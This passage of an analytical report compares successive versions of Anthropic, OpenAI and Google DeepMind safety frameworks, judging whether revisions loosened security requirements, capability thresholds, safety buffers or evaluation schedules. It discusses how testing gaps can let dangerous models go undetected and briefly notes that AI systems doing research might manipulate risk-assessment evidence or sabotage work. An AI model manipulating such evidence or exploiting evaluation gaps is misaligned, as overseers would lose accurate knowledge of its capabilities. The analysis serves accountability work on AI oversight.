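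The answer is no for the security changes in the same revision, because OpenAI strengthened its requirements. The first framework gave examples of what protecting a high-risk model "might require", such as limiting access to a short list of named people. In version 2, OpenAI says it "will require" a long list of practices, including multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits.

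OpenAI chose a list for security and an outcome for misuse in the same document. This is probably because computer security has decades of established standards to draw on, several of which OpenAI names, while nobody yet has a settled method for stopping jailbreaks. If so, the case for outcome standards is strongest when a field is young and weakens as the field matures.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

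Google DeepMind assigns a security level to each of its capability thresholds. The levels come from a scale that RAND, a research organization, created for protecting model weights. Higher levels protect against more capable attackers. The table shows the level each version of the framework recommends.

| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (biological only in 1.0) | Not set | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
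| Cyberattacks | Not set | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | 2 | 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | Not set | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Not set | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Google DeepMind has never lowered the security levels it recommends. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) defined five security levels of its own but left matching them to thresholds for later. Google DeepMind (2025) matched them in version 2.0. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, kept the same recommended levels and added one for its new manipulation threshold. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), raised the level for all the misuse thresholds and left the levels for the AI research thresholds unchanged.

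For version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the answer is no, because version 1.0 promised only "appropriate" security at each threshold and set no specific level that could be lowered. The numbers in the two versions can't be compared directly, because Google DeepMind switched from its own scale to RAND's. Level 1 on its own scale, the first step above ordinary industry practice, was roughly level 3 on RAND's. Version 2.0 recommends a lower level than that for weapons and cyberattacks, so Google DeepMind may have scaled back its plans, but it didn't weaken a requirement.

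Level 2+ in version 3.1 starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider risk, and exercises that simulate a sophisticated attack. The old level remains as a minimum, so the question correctly gets a no. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, supports that answer. It counts the stronger security standard among the revision's main improvements, especially for its attention to insiders. Its main criticisms concern vague new thresholds and thin oversight, which fall under other questions.

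This tightening is limited because the levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because other developers of similar models do no better. Question 5 covers whether a duty should depend on what rivals do, as well as Anthropic's decision in version 3.0 to turn some future safeguards into recommendations for the industry.

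The reworded question does flag another change in version 3.1. Under version 3.0, if a model had reached one of the AI-research thresholds, Google DeepMind had to review a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low, before any "large scale" use inside the company. Version 3.1 instead requires the review before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research. The review now covers small but dangerous projects, but the answer to the question is still yes because large projects that Google DeepMind considers harmless no longer need one. The flag is probably needless, since large-scale internal use of a model that good at AI research would usually involve AI research and so still require review. Google DeepMind's own list of changes omits this one.

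### The scores

Only three of the nine changes below have a reference judgement. On those three, the reworded question produced two hits and one correct no. With the original wording, both hits would have been misses. The evidence for the Anthropic hit is weaker than for the OpenAI one because it is a single reader's comment, part of which the reader withdrew.

| Change | Answer | Reference judgement | Result |
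|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: ASL-3 controls become outcomes | Yes (unclear as first worded) | A commenter objected that Anthropic no longer defined safeguards in advance | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.0: ASL-3 security excludes targeted attacks by states | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 2.0: summary of ASL-2 omits monitoring for scaled abuse | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 2.0: more users can qualify for reduced safeguards | Yes | None known | Not counted |
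| OpenAI 2: "sufficiently minimize" replaces the medium-risk ceiling | Yes (unclear as first worded) | An outside reader criticized the lack of a set level of assurance | Hit |
| OpenAI 2: security practices become required | No | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: thresholds get their first security levels | No | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: level 2+ for misuse thresholds | No | The GovAI member's post called the standard stronger | Correct no |
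| Google DeepMind 3.1: review covers high-risk instead of large-scale internal use | Yes | None known | Not counted |

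## Question 2: would a dangerous model trigger the requirements later, or never?

The Triggers question covers changes that keep the safeguards but mean a dangerous model would trigger them later or never. A developer can do this by raising a threshold, removing a whole category of risk, or rewording a threshold so that it applies to a different set of models.

Raised thresholds and removed categories are usually easy to recognize. Rewording is harder to judge because both texts may sound equally strict. A scorer can test a rewording by trying to describe a model that would have triggered the requirements under the old text but would not under the new one. If the scorer can describe one that a developer might realistically build, the answer is yes. The model has to be realistic because almost any rewording excludes some conceivable model.

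### A raised threshold: autonomous replication

Anthropic's first framework called for stronger safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. This means the model can get money or computing power, copy itself to other machines and keep running without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but doesn't yet have to apply them.

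Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had adopted the old threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the real threats were. It now believed that replication at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

That is a reasonable conclusion for a company to reach in a year. A model that copies itself to a server it has rented hasn't yet hurt anyone, and classifiers that screen for weapons requests would do little about it. But the old rule specified in advance what would happen, whereas under the new one Anthropic has to decide again after seeing more test results.

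The answer is yes. A model that could replicate itself, but was no help with weapons and only a mediocre researcher, would have needed ASL-3 safeguards under version 1.0 but not under version 2.0. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same revision, which partly covers the same worry, but under the scoring rules an added threshold can't cancel a weakened one. The flag is a hit because Anthropic acknowledged that the ability to replicate no longer triggers safeguards automatically.

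### A removed category: persuasion

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. It would rate a model high if the model's content could sway people as effectively as someone who changes opinion across a whole country, and critical if the model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. By early 2025, OpenAI had rated several models medium for persuasion, including o1 and GPT-4.5. In version 2, it stopped tracking persuasion.

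OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and its investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Version 2 also requires that the possible harm from a tracked capability be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last condition poorly because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. It also fits poorly with the definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, injuries and economic damage.

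Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded a group to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune that the downgrade looked like a mistake when language models were growing more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy and the media, told Fortune that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or in authoritarian states.

The old framework would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored high on persuasion with its safeguards on. The usage rules and investigations that replaced this requirement mostly deal with people after they have access to a model. They are adequate only if OpenAI can find and stop a manipulation campaign before it does much damage.

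Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0. A model meets it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old category, so it partly answers the worry that persuasion is too diffuse to track, though Google DeepMind still has to decide how much change is "substantial". Including the threshold makes it harder to argue that manipulation has no place in a safety framework, even though it doesn't prove that anyone can measure manipulation well.

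Under OpenAI's change, a dangerous model would never trigger the requirements, because the threshold it would have met no longer exists. Under Google DeepMind's change, it would still trigger them, and no later than before. OpenAI's version 2 also removes part of a category. The first framework tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, but version 2 tracks only chemical and biological ones. It moves nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects that have no thresholds yet, so a model that is dangerous in those areas would not currently trigger the requirements either.

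### Added and split thresholds

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework appears only to tighten the requirements. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Any model that met an old threshold still meets it, so the change would not let a dangerous model trigger the requirements later or avoid them altogether.

Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for models that can fully automate entry-level AI research and one for models that dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. A split can delay a requirement if both abilities used to call for the same safeguards and one now calls for lighter ones. That may have happened here. When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it said that a model able to do complex AI research independently would need elevated security, "potentially"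 ASL-4 or higher. After the split, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed ASL-3 security. But the best answer is unclear, because "potentially" did not commit Anthropic to ASL-4 or higher, and it had not yet defined ASL-4 in detail.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has reworded this threshold more often than any other. The table shows its development.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
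|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically accelerates the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or progress at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration |
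| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions, and even greater acceleration must seem likely |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer has a threshold for replacing entry-level researchers. Another row of its table covers AI systems with the opportunity for serious sabotage, which was Anthropic's main worry about models that could replace those researchers. But for that row, Anthropic plans to describe its models and monitoring in Risk Reports, and doesn't mention ASL-3 security. The answer to Question 2 is therefore yes, although the practical effect may have been small, because a model that good at research would probably need ASL-3 safeguards under the weapons threshold anyway.

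Anthropic added in the same version that it "may be sensible" to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. It had just dropped a threshold of roughly that kind. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's first Risk Report overlooked substantial acceleration that could come before full automation. METR was criticizing the report's argument, not the missing threshold, so its objection doesn't count as a reference judgement here, but it shows why an earlier trigger would be useful.

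#### A new yardstick in version 3.1

Version 3.0 measured progress against a fixed period. Anthropic had estimated in version 2.1 that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At double that pace, it would have grown more than 1,000-fold in a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the fixed period with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The new baseline is closer to what the company cares about, which is how much difference automation makes, but it is much harder to check. Outsiders could roughly estimate progress from 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would now progress if its staff worked largely without AI.

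If progress without AI would now be slower than in 2018–2024, a smaller speed-up than before would meet the threshold, and if it would be faster, a larger one would be needed. We can't tell from the two texts which is the case, so the answer is unclear. Anthropic acknowledged that the change was partly substantive but did not say that it loosened anything.

#### What doubling means

Anthropic explains the doubling in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year the computation used for training grows 3-fold and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as useful. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. "Double the rate of progress" means getting two normal years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Because the gains multiply, 18-fold growth would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. The 9-fold figure is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's actual progress.

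Anthropic also warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the two could differ. If training compute and algorithms each normally improve 3-fold a year, together they give a 9-fold gain, and doubling progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. If training compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computation for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computation takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

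Cotra puts the initial increase at 4 to 9 times, allowing for some uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. She thinks it may now have to be about 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. These estimates depend heavily on the model behind them, but they suggest that AI could make each researcher several times as productive before Anthropic met the threshold.

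#### The cases that version 3.4 excludes

The July 2026 wording adds a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. The effect is clearest when progress would otherwise be slowing down, perhaps because computing power or good ideas are running short. The figures below are invented, and in each case the fastest earlier rate was 9-fold a year.

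| Case | Rate expected without AI | Actual rate | Rate needed under 3.1 | Rate needed under 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | 9-fold | 81-fold | 81-fold (met) | 81-fold (met) |
| Progress is constant | 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold (met) | 81-fold (not met) |
| Progress slows | 2-fold | 6-fold | 4-fold (met) | 81-fold (not met) |

In the last two cases, AI has at least doubled the pace, yet progress looks ordinary or disappointing from outside. Version 3.1 could count both cases if automation might still lead to greater acceleration. Version 3.4 excludes them, and Anthropic explains in the change log that it considered the case where overall progress was constant or slowing but dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools, and decided that this would not cross the threshold.

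Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same speed. This is a good argument if the danger is that new capabilities arrive too fast for anyone to prepare.

This argument is weaker if the danger is that AI does most of the work. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that AI systems might be responsible for much of the research behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. They could do that just as well if a laboratory's overall progress was flat. The other route to the threshold, full replacement of the research staff, would cover the most extreme case, and the row on misaligned models calls for earlier reporting. Several of the stronger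 measures would still come later.

The answer is therefore a clear yes. The reference judgement is less clear. Anthropic names the excluded case but presents it as the answer to a question raised in discussion, which is not quite an admission that it loosened the rule. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expected developers to modify a threshold whenever crossing it seemed harmless, and argued that they should honour it anyway. Together, the two sources support a hit.

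#### How close Anthropic was

The wording soon mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

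Anthropic's framework has no threshold by that name. METR almost certainly means the doubling test within the automated-research threshold, which is how Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, understands it. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the footnote's example, that is about 76-fold growth in a year, just short of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

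METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the normal rate is 9-fold growth a year, this range implies growth of 17-fold to 729-fold a year, with values on both sides of the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

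In a case this close, the choice of baseline could decide the result. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, version 3.4 could use it as the baseline to be doubled, whereas version 3.1 used only the rate expected without AI, which may have been lower. Outsiders can't tell whether the new wording changed the result for the July models. In a fuller review before 8 July, reviewers could have asked Anthropic to apply both wordings to the same data.

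Anthropic then judged, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November, that this model had not met the automated-research threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, it announced that the company had met the same threshold. It based this announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

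The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. METR's finding was about the models of July, the system card about a single model, and the prospectus about where the company's research was heading. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless objected to the system card's decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, pointing to METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

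Counting expectations makes the threshold more useful because Anthropic can act before the faster progress shows up in finished models. But it also creates a gap in version 3.4, which requires Anthropic to get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold without naming a model that crossed it, so it isn't clear whether the review requirement applies yet.

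### Better aim, or a later trigger?

In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can stand in for scarce human experts, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. But the weapon's consequences now only have to be comparable to those of COVID-19.

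The model therefore has to contribute more, but to a less destructive weapon. Two invented models show why this could go either way.

| Model | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps an expert team with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace the specialist | Met | Not met |
| Replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |

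The other details are just as mixed. Anthropic's new example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Having more money reduces the help the team needs from the model, but having less expert backing increases it. Anthropic also says that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is a useful protection, because each new model might otherwise seem to add only a little to the last one. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had done the reverse with the automated-research threshold by dropping a fixed period of comparison.

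The answer is yes, because the first model in the table is realistic. Software often becomes a helpful assistant well before it can replace a leading expert. This doesn't show that the new threshold is weaker overall, because a developer could have used the old requirement for damage "far beyond" COVID-19 to argue that almost no model qualified.

Anthropic's recent tests show how much can depend on the wording. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing rare experts (*System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the company's more detailed results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in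 the 16 hours allowed.

Those figures suggest significant help. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was repeatedly wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, so it was far from replacing a top specialist. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to rely more on the severity of the possible weapon to explain why the model fell short.

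Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the new threshold, but asked what result would have. That complaint is fair, but it concerns the tests rather than whether the revision deserved review, so the change stays out of the count.

### The scores

Three of the ten changes have a reference judgement, and the question flagged all three. A reader could have spotted the problem in two of them from the change log alone, because Anthropic described what it was excluding. None of the ten has outside evidence that a flag was unnecessary, so these results can't show how often the question raises false alarms.

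| Change | Answer | Reference judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Yes | Anthropic acknowledged that it no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Hit |
| OpenAI 2: persuasion no longer tracked | Yes | Critics quoted in Fortune objected | Hit |
| OpenAI 2: nuclear and radiological risks lose their thresholds | Yes | None known | Not counted |
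| Google DeepMind 3.0: new threshold for harmful manipulation | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 2.1: new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 2.1: AI research threshold split in two | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: no threshold for replacing entry-level researchers | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.1: research progress measured against a world without AI help | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
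| Anthropic 3.3: novel-weapons threshold requires replacing scarce experts | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.4: progress must also double the fastest earlier rate | Yes | Anthropic named a case it excludes; Mowshowitz criticized modifying thresholds | Hit |

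## Questions 3 and 4: is the margin thinner, or the testing weaker?

A model may become dangerous between tests, even if the developer keeps the same thresholds and safeguards. The developer can guard against this by acting well before the danger point, which the Margin question covers, and by testing often and well, which the Detection question covers.

The safety margin and the testing schedule depend on each other. Suppose a developer acts once a model is within a factor of B of the danger point, measured in effective compute, and its models grow by a factor of G between tests. A model that falls just short of triggering action is B times below the danger point. By the next test it has grown by a factor of G, so it is still below the danger point if G is less than B.

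If a developer keeps a 6-fold buffer and tests after every 4-fold rise, a model cannot cross the danger point between tests. It can if the developer cuts the buffer to 3-fold and tests as often as before, or keeps the 6-fold buffer but waits for an 8-fold rise before testing again. A reviewer who asked only about the buffer or only about the testing would miss one of these changes.

Bad tests can do as much harm as infrequent ones. If a test makes a model appear to have half its real effective compute, the developer needs an 8-fold buffer to cover a 4-fold rise.

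### Anthropic's 6-fold buffer

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every 4-fold rise in effective compute, including during training. It designed the tests to give an early warning, aiming for a 6-fold buffer before the danger point. If the danger point is 600 units of effective compute, the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units triggers no warning, so training continues until the next test at 396, still about 1.5 times below the danger point. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that it could keep training while the testers worked.

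The buffer also had to cover progress that the compute figure might miss. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from results such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which may barely reflect gains from better tools or prompts, so it also tested every three months. Suppose such gains were worth a 1.5-fold rise in compute every three months (an invented figure). In the worst case, a model could then advance 4 × 1.5 = 6-fold between tests, which would use the whole buffer but not exceed it.

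Version 2.0 has no fixed buffer. Anthropic instead has to show that a model is far enough below each threshold, and the next full test is still due after a 4-fold rise. On the same scale as before:

| Model's level when tested | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Level when a 4-fold rise makes the next test due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | No warning | Anthropic judges whether this is far enough below 600 | 360 |
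| 120 | Warning | Same judgement | 480 |
| 200 | Warning | Same judgement | 800, past the danger point |

Any model that starts between 150 and 600 could cross the danger point before it had grown 4-fold. Version 1.0 would already have required Anthropic to switch on stronger security for such a model, or to pause training if that security wasn't ready. Under version 2.0, a careful assessor should conclude that a model at 200 is too close, but the text sets no distance at which Anthropic must conclude this. When a model is barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than a 4-fold rise, but doesn't have to.

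Anthropic's reason was that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. This is easy to believe, because to check that a test gives its warning 6-fold early, a developer has to know what a model with six times the compute could do before anyone has built it. Anthropic also admitted that in one domain it hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so the 6-fold buffer in that domain may never have existed in practice.

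Still, uncertainty about a margin is usually a reason to make it bigger. Anthropic could have kept 6-fold as a target, or tested after every 2-fold rise until its predictions improved. Version 2.0 instead calls for informal forecasts of how much test results will improve before the next round. In a footnote, Anthropic says it will try to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them for judgements about risk, which suggests it couldn't yet. The company thought the danger was minimal for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

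Version 2.0 does have one advantage. Anthropic bears the burden of proof and must treat a model as having crossed the threshold when there is doubt, which could make it act earlier than a 6-fold buffer would. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out, as the rule requires, was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

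The current policy seems to have moved the burden of proof. In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold met "if we determine" that its models could replace the research staff or that progress has dramatically accelerated. Inconclusive evidence used to count in favour of acting, but under this wording it no longer does. The change probably dates from the version 3.0 rewrite, which took effect two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6.

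Nobody can say that the gap shrank under version 2.0, because the new text doesn't set one. The Safeguards question had the same difficulty, and the solution is similar. The Margin question should be about the smallest gap the text allows. Version 1.0 aimed for 6-fold, and under version 2.0 Anthropic could comply with any gap it could argue for, so the answer is yes. Anthropic's disclosure supports the flag, though the admission is indirect because the company presented the change as noting a limit of its techniques.

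### Four lapses and a longer interval

The missing buffer was one of four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. The company had also finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests also didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have found this out, so the company deserves some credit for publishing it.

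The missing techniques can change a result. One was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Version 1.0 set a pass mark of 50% for its tests of autonomous replication, so this model would fall far short with one attempt and pass with ten. The gain is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. The other technique was asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps systematically.

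Anthropic responded to the late tests by relaxing the rule. A two-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay, but version 2.0 doubled the testing interval to six months. It also says testing should ideally finish within about a month after the six months end. Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse, since the three extra days had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better.

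Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the rushed tests understated the model's capabilities. Suppose again that better tools and fine-tuning add the equivalent of a 1.5-fold rise in compute every three months. If rushed tests understate a model by a factor of 2, then just before the next quarterly test the model could be 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as advanced as the developer thinks. With accurate tests every six months, it could be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as advanced, so the longer interval is better. If rushed tests understate the model by a factor of only 1.2, the quarterly figure falls to 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, and the shorter interval is better.

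Anthropic gave no estimate of how much its rushed tests missed, so outsiders can't tell which case applied. The company could also have combined quick tests every three months with thorough ones every six. Version 1.0 already let it start with something as simple as a multiple-choice test and test further only if the model did well.

The wait may have less than doubled in practice, because the 4-fold rule stayed in place. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018–2024, a 4-fold rise takes a little under five months. The full six months would mostly matter for models that improve through fine-tuning and tools, and those gains are the hardest to measure. Anthropic counts them in calendar time because it has no better metric.

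The answer on Detection is yes, and the flag is a hit because Anthropic said openly that it had extended the interval.

### From fixed tests to an argued case

Version 1.0 was most specific about autonomous replication, which version 2.0 demoted to a checkpoint. It had a list of tasks and the 50% pass mark. For weapons, Anthropic was still developing tests with outside experts. Version 2.0 replaced this with an affirmative case, which is a written argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. The case has four parts:

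- an account of the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could cause harm with the model, and of what the model would have to be able to do
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks those skills, with an explanation of why the results came out as they did
- a demonstration that researchers with realistic resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model
- the informal forecasts of how results will change before the next round

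This asks for more than a score on a list of tasks. A developer that has to explain its results is more likely to notice that a model failed because of a broken tool. But a fixed task list and pass mark let an auditor check a result without trusting the developer's reasoning, and version 2.0 has neither. It does still have one concrete marker, which is that Anthropic can rule out the AI research threshold by showing that a model can't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

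The answer to the Detection question is unclear because the new testing is broader but less fixed in advance. The commenter who complained that nothing was predefined later conceded the point about tests, so no remaining criticism is available to compare the answer with.

Version 2.0 also dropped a rule about how much further work on a model testers should allow for. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain one through further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. That work could include fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples), tools and better prompts. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the rule covered any dangerous ability that less than $1 million of such work could bring out. The rule was formally part of the definition of a dangerous model, but it also set how much effort testers should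 put into bringing out dangerous abilities.

Under version 2.0, testers need enough resources to judge what a realistic attacker could achieve. They must at least do basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and rarely refuses. Basing the testing effort on attackers makes sense, because a terrorist group's budget doesn't grow when Anthropic spends more on training. But testers can now do less than the 1% rule implied if they think attackers are poor or unskilled, so the answer on Detection is yes.

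### Fine-tuned models at OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework was stricter about fine-tuning. The company said it would test both base models and versions it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. For biology, this might mean training a model further on laboratory protocols and seeing whether it got better at solving problems in the lab.

In version 2, OpenAI aims to test a model at its most capable settings, with the best available supporting software and almost no refusals. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of how to match the tests to users' access, "if the weights will be released". Testers may still have to fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing, but that shows what the model can already do, whereas the old tests also tried to add skills.

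Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, correctly said that OpenAI had omitted this from its list of changes. In the closest of the twelve items, OpenAI says it will "provide more detail" on how it draws out capabilities. A reader of the list would probably think that testing had, if anything, become more thorough.

There is a case for the change as long as nobody steals the weights. Most people who use a model through OpenAI's products can't retrain it however they like, and version 2 treats a decision to offer fine-tuning as a possible reason for new tests. But OpenAI requires its High standard of security only for models that reach the High threshold. If a model tests just below that threshold without fine-tuning, OpenAI doesn't have to protect its weights to that standard, and a thief could fine-tune the model past the threshold. Anthropic's version 2.0 partly avoids this problem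 by telling testers to assume that theft is possible.

The answer on Detection is yes, and Adler's criticism makes the flag a hit.

It is unclear whether the growing role of automated tests weakens OpenAI's testing. OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional "deep dives" by experts to validate them. If a model stays below the thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that it needs no further work. An automated test that misses something could keep missing it in later releases until a deep dive finds the error. But the first framework didn't require expert testing before each release either, so OpenAI did not clearly drop a duty.

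### From compute to release dates

All three developers began with a rule that tied tests to the growth of effective compute. The table converts each rule into a length of time, using Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year.

| Framework | When tests are due | Time for that rise in compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta | After any rise of more than 2-fold or a major algorithmic breakthrough; also before, during and after training | 2.3 months |
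| Anthropic 1.0 | After every 4-fold rise, and every 3 months | 4.7 months |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | After every 6-fold rise, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (both aims) | 6 months |
| Anthropic 2.0 | After a 4-fold rise or 6 months of other improvements | 4.7 months |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | "Regularly" | No figure |
| OpenAI 2 | Before each release the framework covers; during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk | No figure |
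| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google; again if a later version is materially more capable | No figure |
| Anthropic 3.4 | No testing interval; a Risk Report every 3–6 months | No figure |

OpenAI's old rule was the most demanding. It would have required about four rounds of tests during development if effective compute grew 16-fold. Under version 2, OpenAI might run one round, just before release.

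Under its first rule, Google DeepMind wanted its early warning tests to trigger before a model came within 6-fold of a Critical Capability Level, and planned to retest after every 6-fold rise. The buffer was only guaranteed to equal the testing interval, so a model that just missed triggering the warning could reach the critical level as the next test came due. Anthropic's scheme had a factor of 1.5 to spare. The forum post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* pointed out that Google DeepMind's testing schedule was an aim rather than a commitment.

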